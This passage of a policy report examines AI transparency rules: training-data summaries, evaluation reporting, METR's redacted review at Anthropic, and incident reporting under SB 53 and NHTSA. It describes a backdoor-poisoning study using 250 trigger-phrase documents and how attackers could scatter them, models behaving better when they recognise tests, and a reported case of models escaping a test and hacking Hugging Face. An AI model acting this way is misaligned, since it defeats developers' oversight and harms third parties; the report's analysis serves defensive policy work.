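At first, few developers published summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for them in January 2026. They found four clearly labelled summaries, from Hugging Face, a Swiss public project, a Polish volunteer project and the image company Bria AI. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Microsoft had posted a similar document for one model. In it, Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

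The number of summaries grew as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab, the Trinity College Dublin group where two of the three researchers work, had found 39 by 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission gained the power to fine providers. Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now has 80 summaries and names 46 models that the lab thinks should have one but don't.

The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to act on it. One summary from Pleias, a small French developer, got A+ for both, and the Swiss project got A and A+. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ and D+, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got C and D+. The grades are partly a matter of judgement, and the lab marks providers down for leaving optional fields blank. Open projects find the form easier because they often use public datasets they are willing to name. Still, several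 small developers, for whom the lighter tier exists, have published better records than the largest companies.

*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published a month later, gives categories such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories" in the space for domain names. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions "Top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net". The difference between 400,000 names and 1,000 has not mattered yet because the large companies have supplied none.

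Another omission would be easier to fix. Both companies name Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but not which of its dated editions they used. Anyone can download these editions, so if developers gave the dates, researchers could search the same pages for test questions or planted text without needing data from the developer. The dates would fit on one line and reveal little to competitors, since other developers use the archive too.

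The lab also noted that xAI's summary for its Grok model did not mention any steps to remove child sexual abuse material, although the template gives this as an example of illegal content. Readers can't tell from the summary whether xAI removed such material.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted developers that had not published a summary. However, the Commission has said that it will not check whether particular works were in the training data. Unless it checks summaries in some other way, even a complete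 one would be unverified.

### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a summary under twelve headings, including the sources of the data, how the data serve the system's purpose, the number of data points (a range will do), and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. Small developers must meet the same requirements. The heading on cleaning is broader than the Commission's. A developer must describe any processing and its purpose, which could include the removal of dangerous biology data. But the law requires only a "high-level summary", so a sentence may be enough.

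Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls the early postings broad and vague. OpenAI's, for example, lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Most large developers could truthfully publish the same list. Orr's main objection is that even a detailed list of contents would not explain the developer's choices. The reasons for those choices can matter as much for safety as the choices themselves, since a developer might keep a set of virology papers because it judged them harmless or because nobody checked them.

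xAI sued to block the law. It argued that making it reveal trade secrets would violate the Fifth Amendment, which limits the government's power to take property, and that the required statements were compelled speech under the First. A federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing. Meanwhile the law remains in force. xAI has also published summaries for two of its models under the EU's rules, which require more detail on some points, though it could argue that those summaries reveal no secrets because they are so general.

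### 250 poisoned documents

An attacker can try to tamper with a model by posting text online for developers to collect. Researchers had often assumed that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in October 2025. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data that began like ordinary web pages and continued with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They wanted the models to behave normally until a user typed the phrase, then produce nonsense.

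A hundred such documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion the largest model was trained on.

It is uncertain whether so few documents could teach a model to do something more dangerous than produce gibberish, such as write insecure code on command. The models in the experiment were much smaller than today's leading ones, and later safety training might remove the behaviour. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

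But a list of the largest sources is poorly suited to finding such an attack. If all 260 billion tokens came from public text datasets, the Commission's template would require a developer to name only datasets with more than 7.8 billion tokens, about 18,600 times the size of the poisoned text. The attacker could put one document on each of 250 obscure websites, none of them near the top of any list, or post them all on a popular forum, which the list would name without showing anything wrong. National totals of chemical releases have the same problem, since they barely changed when one county's figures disappeared.

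To find the documents, an investigator needs a full-text searchable index of the training data that gives each document's address and collection date. If users discovered a trigger phrase in one model, the investigator could search for it, find out who had posted it, and check which other models had been trained on the same pages.

### Checking that hazardous material is gone

Filtering training data is one of the more promising ways to keep a model from helping with biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on ordinary data and some on data with text about dangerous biology removed. They used a list of technical terms to find suspicious documents, then a classifier (a small model that sorts text) to decide which to remove.

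The filtered models knew much less about the subject, and their other abilities did not suffer. When further trained on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, they resisted acquiring this knowledge far better than models whose safeguards had been added after training. However, they could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt, so filtering is weaker protection for a model that can search the web.

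An outsider can't tell from the European Commission's form whether a developer has removed dangerous scientific papers from its training data. The section on removal covers only content that is illegal in the EU, and a paper on making a virus spread more easily is usually legal. OpenAI's summary states that its data was filtered for "safety" and that its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules and classifiers. A developer could write that whether it had removed every dangerous paper or only a few.

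To confirm the filtering, an outside assessor would need the following records:

- the list of terms and the exact version of the classifier
- the number of documents removed from each source
- how often the classifier was wrong on documents that experts had labelled by hand
- which data went through the filter, including licensed and synthetic data
- a random sample of the documents that the developer kept

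The error rate is the most useful of these. If a crawl contained 20,000 dangerous papers and the classifier missed 5 per cent, the model would still have been trained on 1,000 of them.

Some developers publish enough for anyone to check their work. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of public domain and openly licensed text, came with the filtered dataset and all the code used to collect and process it. Publishing this much about biology filtering would be unwise, because a file of everything the filter had removed would show somebody planning an attack what to read.

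### Why developers prefer summaries

Developers' strongest argument against disclosing more is that the choice and mixture of data is a large part of why one model is better than another. The Commission largely accepted this. Its template doesn't require the exact mix, lets developers answer yes or no on licensed data, and requires the names of other private datasets only if they are already public. Open Future replies in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that completed summaries would reveal no trade secrets, because the big developers use much the same public data. This is persuasive for Common Crawl, but less so for proportions and filter settings.

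Copyright is another reason. Authors who want to sue can use a list of sources as evidence, and the sums are large. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. Orr thinks the lawsuits have given developers a reason to be secretive. Safety researchers lose information as a result, though much of what they need, such as the filter's error rate and the editions of Common Crawl, would help most authors' lawyers less than a list of books.

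Developers can also point to the size of the data. Reading ten trillion tokens without a break would take one person about 57,000 years, so human readers need some kind of summary. Storing the text is much easier, because it would take up roughly 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives, although images and video need far more. A small developer that uses public datasets could keep a good record with little more than the datasets' names and versions and the filtering code.

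### Records held for regulators only

A developer could keep the full record and show it only to officials. This already happens in part, because most providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the AI Office on how they obtained, selected and filtered their data. This confidential documentation can include details that a public summary leaves out, but it is still the developer's description of the data, so officials can't use it to search the data for a trigger phrase.

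Secrecy also has drawbacks. The FDA had counts of surgical stapler failures that surgeons could not see, and for years it did not change its rules. If only officials have the training records, they might likewise lack the time or skill to examine them.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes membership access, an option between a summary and full access in which an outsider submits a document and learns only whether it was in the training data. People who write a test could submit its questions to find out whether they were in the training data. This works for leaked tests because the people checking know what to look for. It does not help find an unknown poisoned document, because somebody has to examine the data itself to do that.

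Regulators would also need to know that the data they were shown was the data the model had learned from. Asking the model won't settle this, since a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it. Shen and colleagues note that statistical tests can help confirm that a model learned from a given text, by comparing the probability the model assigns to it with the probability it assigns to text outside its training data. Showing that no data was left out is much harder. A developer could make later omissions easier to detect by sending the regulator a digital fingerprint of each data file when training begins. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but it would no longer match if somebody changed the file before an inspection.

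## Short reports of AI evaluation results

Developers are more open about test scores than about training data. A score takes up almost no room, and a good one helps to sell the model. The test conditions take more room to describe, and without them a reader can easily mistake a good score on a weak test for evidence that the model is safe.

### What a reader needs besides the score

A score applies to one version of a model. Developers often test an early version while training continues, so a published score may describe a model that no customer ever uses. Naming the tested version and noting what changed before release is enough to warn the reader.

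A short report can give a very different impression of a model depending on which test result it includes. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's commentary on Anthropic's published assessment of the dangers from its own models, describes "Model 2", which Anthropic kept for internal use. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of the best released model, or about a month of progress, on an index that combines many standard tests. But it scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, while the released Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent.

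The reader also has to know whether safeguards were on, because a model that refuses a dangerous question gets the same mark as one that can't answer it. If a developer asks a model 100 questions about growing pathogens, and it refuses 60, answers 30 correctly and gets 10 wrong, it scores 30 per cent. But it was right on three-quarters of the questions it tried, and somebody who got past the refusals might get correct answers to most of the refused questions too. Developers can measure what the model knows by testing with safeguards off, and what an ordinary user could get from it by testing with them on.

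Tools and effort can change a score just as much. On a hacking task, one model may have a web browser, a program for running code and several hours, while another has to answer immediately from memory. A developer close to a release date has little reason to spend weeks finding the set-up that gets the most out of its model, but an attacker may have good reason to. If the developer doesn't describe the set-up, a low score could reflect the limits of the model or of the testing.

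The number of attempts matters for a similar reason. A model with a 5 per cent chance of completing a task on each independent attempt has a 40 per cent chance of doing it at least once in ten attempts, and a 99 per cent chance in a hundred. The higher figures are a better guide to the risk of cyberattacks, because an attacker can see at once whether a break-in has worked. They are less relevant to weapon recipes, because someone would have to test each one in a laboratory.

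A clean result from a small test proves little. A model that misbehaves in 14 per cent of cases has about a one-in-twenty chance of showing no misbehaviour in 20 cases. By the same reasoning, after 300 clean cases the rate is plausibly no more than about 1 per cent. Each mistake also matters more in a small sample. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which relied partly on a survey about how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was too small, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

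Readers need a comparison with people to know whether a score is high. A score of 45 per cent on questions about faulty experiments may seem poor until readers learn that specialists got 25 per cent. The comparison is only useful if the developer explains who the people were and how long they had, since students working from memory are much easier to beat than experts with a library.

Totals also leave out how a model failed. A coding assistant that fails one task in ten by stopping to ask for help is safer than one that fails as often by deleting files. If a model succeeds in 20 of 50 runs and another 10 crash because of faulty test software, the developer can report a success rate of 40 per cent by counting the crashes as failures or 50 per cent by leaving them out. Either figure is defensible if the developer says how it counted the crashes.

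Finally, a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 Risk Report that this only partly undermines its tests of whether models are trustworthy. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them quite a bit, and much more if a model were dangerous. Developers can at least publish how often a model seems to recognise a test. For example, a model that lies in 12 of 1,000 runs has a lying rate of 1.2 per cent. But if it wrote in 400 of the 1,000 runs that it suspected a test, and lied in none of those 400, its rate in the other 600 is 2 per cent.

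### A hiring system with an error rate of 7.4 per cent

In an invented example, a company tests its hiring system on 10,000 past applicants, 800 of whom belong to one ethnic group. The system wrongly rejects 24 per cent of that group and 6 per cent of the other 9,200 applicants. The company publishes only the overall rate, 7.4 per cent.

| | The 800 | The other 9,200 | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
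| Wrongly rejected by the first version | 192 (24%) | 552 (6%) | 744 (7.4%) |
| Wrongly rejected by the update | 240 (30%) | 460 (5%) | 700 (7.0%) |

An employer comparing the overall rates would choose the update. But the update is six times as likely to wrongly reject applicants from the smaller group as other applicants, up from four times for the first version. The company could publish lower overall error rates every year while the system kept getting worse for the smaller group.

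Publishing the number of applicants and errors for each group would solve this, but only if the company had tested enough people from each group. In a test of 100 applicants with the same proportions, eight would have come from the smaller group. The first version would have had an 11 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting none of them, in which case the company could have truthfully reported no errors for that group.

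The company should also say whether its percentages are shares of all applicants or only of qualified ones. If they are shares of all applicants, and only half of each group were qualified, the first version wrongly rejected 48 per cent of the qualified applicants in the smaller group, twice the published rate.

Some companies can't produce these figures because they never recorded which group an applicant belonged to. A firm may have good legal reasons not to ask about sensitive traits such as ethnicity and disability. An outsider would then have to run a new test with applicants whose backgrounds are known.

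### What published reports leave out

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a standard for detailed reports on tests of whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria, in six categories, include most of the conditions above, such as how hard the developer tried to draw out the model's abilities and how people did on the same questions. Developers can use the criteria as a checklist, and outsiders can use them to judge a report. McCaslin and colleagues thought the standard was necessary because published reports often lacked the information an outsider would need to vouch for the tests.

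*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used the standard to compare three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each developer could have improved its report by adding the kinds of useful details found in its competitors' reports. All three reports were weak on examples of the test questions and on the conditions in which the model answered them. These reports were among the most detailed available, so the typical report was probably worse. However, the developers wrote them before the standard existed and have had more than a year to improve.

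Developers have a reason to hold back some test questions, because questions about weapons can be dangerous in themselves and later models may learn the answers from the web. These reasons don't apply to the number of attempts or the tools allowed, which don't help an attacker.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure more broadly, scoring companies on 100 indicators that cover data, computing power, testing and the effects of models in use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The drop in scores overstates the decline in disclosure, because the 2025 edition used harder versions of several indicators and included some secretive companies for the first time, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency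 Index* explains.

Writer and AI21 Labs are far smaller than Google or OpenAI, but they came second and third in the index, with scores of 72 and 66. OpenAI scored 35. These results give little support to the idea that only big companies can afford full reports. Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined how 13 organisations document what happens after a model's release and found uneven progress. It warned that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly favour non-public disclosure. The public may therefore be learning less about models even as regulators learn more.

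Public records of AI medical devices have similar gaps, although the FDA reviews most of those devices before sale. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, read the public summaries of 691 devices and found that 46.7 per cent did not describe the study design, 53.3 per cent did not give the size of the training sample, and 95.5 per cent had no information on patients' demographics. A hospital reading a summary without demographics could not tell whether the device had been tested on older patients or worked as well for them. The FDA may have seen information it did not publish, so these figures describe only the public summaries.

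### The two tiers in California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or substantially change an old one, but the required contents depend on whether the developer is large.

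| | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Contact details, release date, languages, types of output | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
| How far outside evaluators took part | No | Yes |
| Other steps taken under its published safety framework | No, and it needs no framework | Yes |
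| Fine for not publishing | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

A smaller frontier developer can therefore release a model with a page about its languages and intended uses, without saying whether it tested the model for help with biological weapons. The law forbids the developer to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but does not require it to mention the subject. Readers of its report could not tell whether it ran careful tests and found no danger or ran no tests at all. The law does require developers in both tiers to report serious incidents.

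The usual fixed-cost argument is weak for companies of this kind. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost around $140 million. Newer chips would lower the cost, but a company with that budget can afford to summarise its tests. Running good tests is a bigger burden than writing them up, and a start-up might have nobody who knows how to test for weapons risk. Lawmakers could have kept the lighter tier and still required one sentence on whether the developer had tested for such risks.

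Revenue, like headcount, is a poor guide to how many people use a model, because a company can give its model away. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company whose revenue passed $500 million in March 2026 stays in the lighter tier until January 2027. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

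Even the large tier's reports can lack detail, because the law requires only a summary and does not list the test conditions it should include. The law also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The hiring system's errors would fall outside that definition however many people it rejected.

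Large developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, so readers should at least know that something is missing. They must also keep the full version for five years.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read both the public and private versions, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. The private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97,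 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess but left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the estimate was so close to the threshold.

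METR published this review on 5 November alongside a longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

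Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Its main public evidence was Anthropic's scores on the combined index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

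Readers can't easily narrow that range, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the public figures as only part of a stronger case that METR could not make openly. That may be right, but outsiders can't confirm it.

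Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. The reason is partly commercial and partly about safety, because a method that speeds up one company's research would also speed up its rivals', and companies racing each other would have less time for testing. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

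Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic declined on 4 December 2026 because publishing the material could help other developers. That reason applies less well to people who could read the evidence in private. Byrne replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), accepting that there was a case against publication but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. In the United States, Mowshowitz has backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

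### Outside access compared with longer documents

A longer report can include more of what a short one omits, but it can still mislead. Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages, and Mowshowitz found almost all of it new and some of it alarming. It gave outside experts much more to challenge than a page of scores would, but it also contained the misleading phrase about a factor of two. One more clause would have corrected the phrase, but only someone who had seen the private version could have known that the clause was needed.

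Outside evaluators can find such errors because they see what the company left out, which is how they caught the missing survey answer in the February report. METR agreed with that report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but judged its evidence inadequate and relied instead on later evidence, including its own tests. A reader with only the published report would not have had good grounds for accepting its conclusion, even though the conclusion was sound.

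Access also has weaknesses. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and partway through the November study it dropped a planned check of how it split computing power between safety and other work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

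Deep access doesn't always lead to heavy redaction. For a review of an earlier report on sabotage, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (February to March 2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where METR noted it. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal document for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but made no redactions. The November study covered how Anthropic builds its models in much more depth, and competitors would want that information most.

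Anthropic presents giving evaluators access to safety information as a substitute for publishing it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), it explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would study the information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". In November they could share their conclusions but not most of the evidence.

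In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that publishing only conclusions about AI risk is not enough. Auditors who check a company's statement about its financial controls have settled methods to follow, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Cotra argues that published evidence lets companies learn from each other's safety methods and lets outside scientists, who don't profit from faster AI development, join the debate. It also lets people judge the evaluators, who could otherwise be careless or too friendly to the company without anyone knowing.

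Access also takes too much time to be the usual remedy for small developers. METR's November study took more than half a year of one person's time, at a company with well-organized data and staff to answer questions. A firm of fifteen people that sells a hiring system could not host such a study, and METR could not visit thousands of firms. But whoever ran the firm's tests had to choose the model version, the tools, the number of attempts and the applicants. They could write those choices down in an afternoon, in about a page, and a customer who doubted the result could then repeat the test.

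## Reporting AI incidents with thresholds and short forms

An accident can't be repeated like a test, so what regulators learn about it depends on who has to report it, how serious it must be and how soon the report is due. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both set such rules, but neither has produced any public data yet. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has more experience. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes of partly or fully self-driving vehicles, and in 2025 it reduced what they have to report.

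### Three sets of rules

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | NHTSA's crash order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | All frontier developers | 106 named manufacturers, suppliers and operators |
| Trigger | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | Certain deaths and injuries, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way | A crash with the system on, above a set severity |
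| Deadline | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 5 days for serious crashes, the following month for others |
| Contents | The Commission's form, so far a draft | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, whether the company was using the model internally | Vehicle, road, damage, system in use, written account |
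| Who sees it | National authorities and the Commission | State officials, with a yearly anonymous summary for the public from 2027 | NHTSA, and the public after redactions |
| Status in December 2026 | Not yet in practice | In force since January 2026 | In force until April 2028 |

Article 73 has no lighter tier for small companies. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than the deadline. The Commission published draft guidance and a draft form in September 2025. Nobody has to file before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

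SB 53 requires frontier developers of all sizes to report incidents, but only large ones can be fined under the law for failing to report.

California's triggers are also narrow. Three of the four require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. SB 53 didn't cover the hack, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state released its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight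 (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's model but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

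### How NHTSA cut its crash reports

NHTSA's order covers two kinds of system. Driver assistance can steer the car and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, does all the driving in at least some conditions. Companies have to report a crash only if the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

NHTSA's 2021 order gave companies one day to report any crash that killed someone, sent someone to the hospital, set off an air bag, required a vehicle to be towed, or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. An updated report was due within ten days. Companies with automated driving systems also had to report their other crashes every month. NHTSA later extended the deadline for air bag and towing cases to five days, and it made larger changes in June 2025.

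| Event | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | Report in 1 day, update in 10 | Report in 5 days, update only if listed details change |
| Pedestrian or cyclist | Any involvement counts | Only if a vehicle strikes them |
| Driver-assistance crash where a vehicle needs a tow but nothing worse happens | Report in 5 days | No report |
| Minor crash of an automated vehicle | Report the following month | Report the following month, unless another vehicle hit it and the damage was $1,000 or less |
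| Month with no crashes | Report saying so | No report |
| Crash that involves two reporting companies | Both report | Usually one reports |

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. Companies usually contacted the agency directly about the worst crashes. Duplicate reports sometimes confused investigators, who couldn't immediately tell that they already knew about the crash. These are good reasons for changing the rules on deadlines and duplicates, and NHTSA probably lost very little information as a result.

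The agency also wanted to help the industry. Its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the changes would let manufacturers "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* notes that some people had expected NHTSA to repeal the order.

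NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319. Part of the drop comes from better estimates and more experienced staff, so the drop doesn't measure how much information the agency lost. A report takes about two hours and costs the company about $250 in staff time. NHTSA expects its analysts to review three-quarters of the reports in 15 minutes each.

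NHTSA does not set lighter reporting requirements for small companies. It reasons that a company with few vehicles will have few crashes, so its burden is already smaller. As with the severe injury reports that OSHA requires of nearly all employers, the burden depends mostly on how many incidents a company has.

NHTSA has kept these terms since. It received fourteen comments when it asked to renew the collection in March 2026, and most supported the renewal while proposing changes. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA rejected nearly all the changes for now but said it planned to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give the public another chance to comment.

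### The crashes that no longer appear

In its 2026 statements, NHTSA doesn't estimate how many past crashes companies would not have had to report under the new rules. But it forecasts 5,425 reports a year on crashes of automated vehicles, and nearly half of these (2,615) are for the less serious crashes that companies report monthly.

The new damage threshold exempts from reporting crashes in which another vehicle hits an automated one and does little damage. Many of these are of no interest, such as when a driver scrapes a parked robotaxi. But suppose a software update makes a company's robotaxis brake suddenly at shadows, and nine drivers run into the back of them in a month, causing about $700 of damage each time. NHTSA would have received nine reports of the same manoeuvre under the old rules, but would now receive none until a crash did more damage or hurt somebody.

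NHTSA accepts that an automated vehicle can contribute to a crash while standing still. It points out that companies must still report the more severe of these crashes, and that the agency also reads consumer complaints and news reports. Manufacturers have a separate legal duty to report safety defects. But complaints are a weaker safeguard for robotaxis than for private cars, because the person most likely to complain about a car that keeps braking for no reason is its owner, and a robotaxi's owner is often the company that runs it.

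No longer requiring reports of tow-away crashes involving driver-assistance cars could be a greater loss. A car that needs towing usually has more than minor damage, and millions of cars have this kind of system. If one drifted off the road into a ditch without setting off an air bag or sending anyone to hospital, its manufacturer would not have to report it. NHTSA asks more of automated vehicles because their software does all the driving. That justifies stricter rules for them, but it doesn't show that towing reports for driver-assistance cars were useless.

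The monthly reports of no crashes contained little detail, but they let NHTSA distinguish companies that had no crashes from those that had failed to report. Now neither sends a report, so the filings no longer show the difference. NHTSA says it looks for unreported crashes in police reports, news stories and complaints. This works best for crashes serious enough to attract attention.

### What companies can redact

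NHTSA publishes the reports every month, which makes its data far more open than California's will be. But a company can claim that three fields are confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires the company to mark the specific words in the written account that it wants withheld and to send a separate request justifying the claim. NHTSA keeps the marked text confidential until its chief counsel decides.

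If the written account of a crash is redacted, the remaining fields might show that a car travelling straight ahead hit a cyclist. The account might have explained that the software mistook the cyclist for a road sign, or that a human had taken over two seconds earlier. Without it, a reader can't tell whether to blame the software. If the software version is also redacted, a researcher can't check whether several crashes followed the same update.

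Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* accepts that some technical details are trade secrets, but argues that companies should rarely, if ever, be able to hide what happened in a crash on a public road. NHTSA replied that federal law bars it from releasing confidential business information, even to state governments. A state transport department that allows robotaxis on its roads may therefore know less about their crashes than NHTSA does. NHTSA promised to keep reviewing whether it could release more.

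### Why crash counts need mileage

Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far they travel. Two invented companies show why this matters.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported in a year | 60 | 12 |
| Miles driven | 30 million | 2 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 2 | 6 |

B's vehicles crash three times as often per mile, but a reader with only the first row would think B is five times safer. Mileage would also help NHTSA track a single company over time, since a fleet that doubles in size will probably have more crashes even if its software improves.

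Differences in what companies know also distort the counts. Automated vehicles usually record a crash in detail, but many driver-assistance cars send little or no data to their manufacturer. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with good data may report more crashes simply because it hears about more of them. A fall in reports after June 2025 could also come from the new thresholds in that year's amendment rather than fewer crashes.

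NHTSA declined to collect mileage because it uses the reports as an early warning of defects, not to compare companies. It can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. Waiting until then is reasonable for a single alarming crash, but less so for a fault that shows up only as a rising rate. An operator that tracks its fleet closely could report its monthly mileage with one extra number.

AI incident reports have the same problem. If a developer discloses three cases in which its model ignored an instruction, the reader needs to know whether the model carried out a thousand tasks or ten million.

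### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

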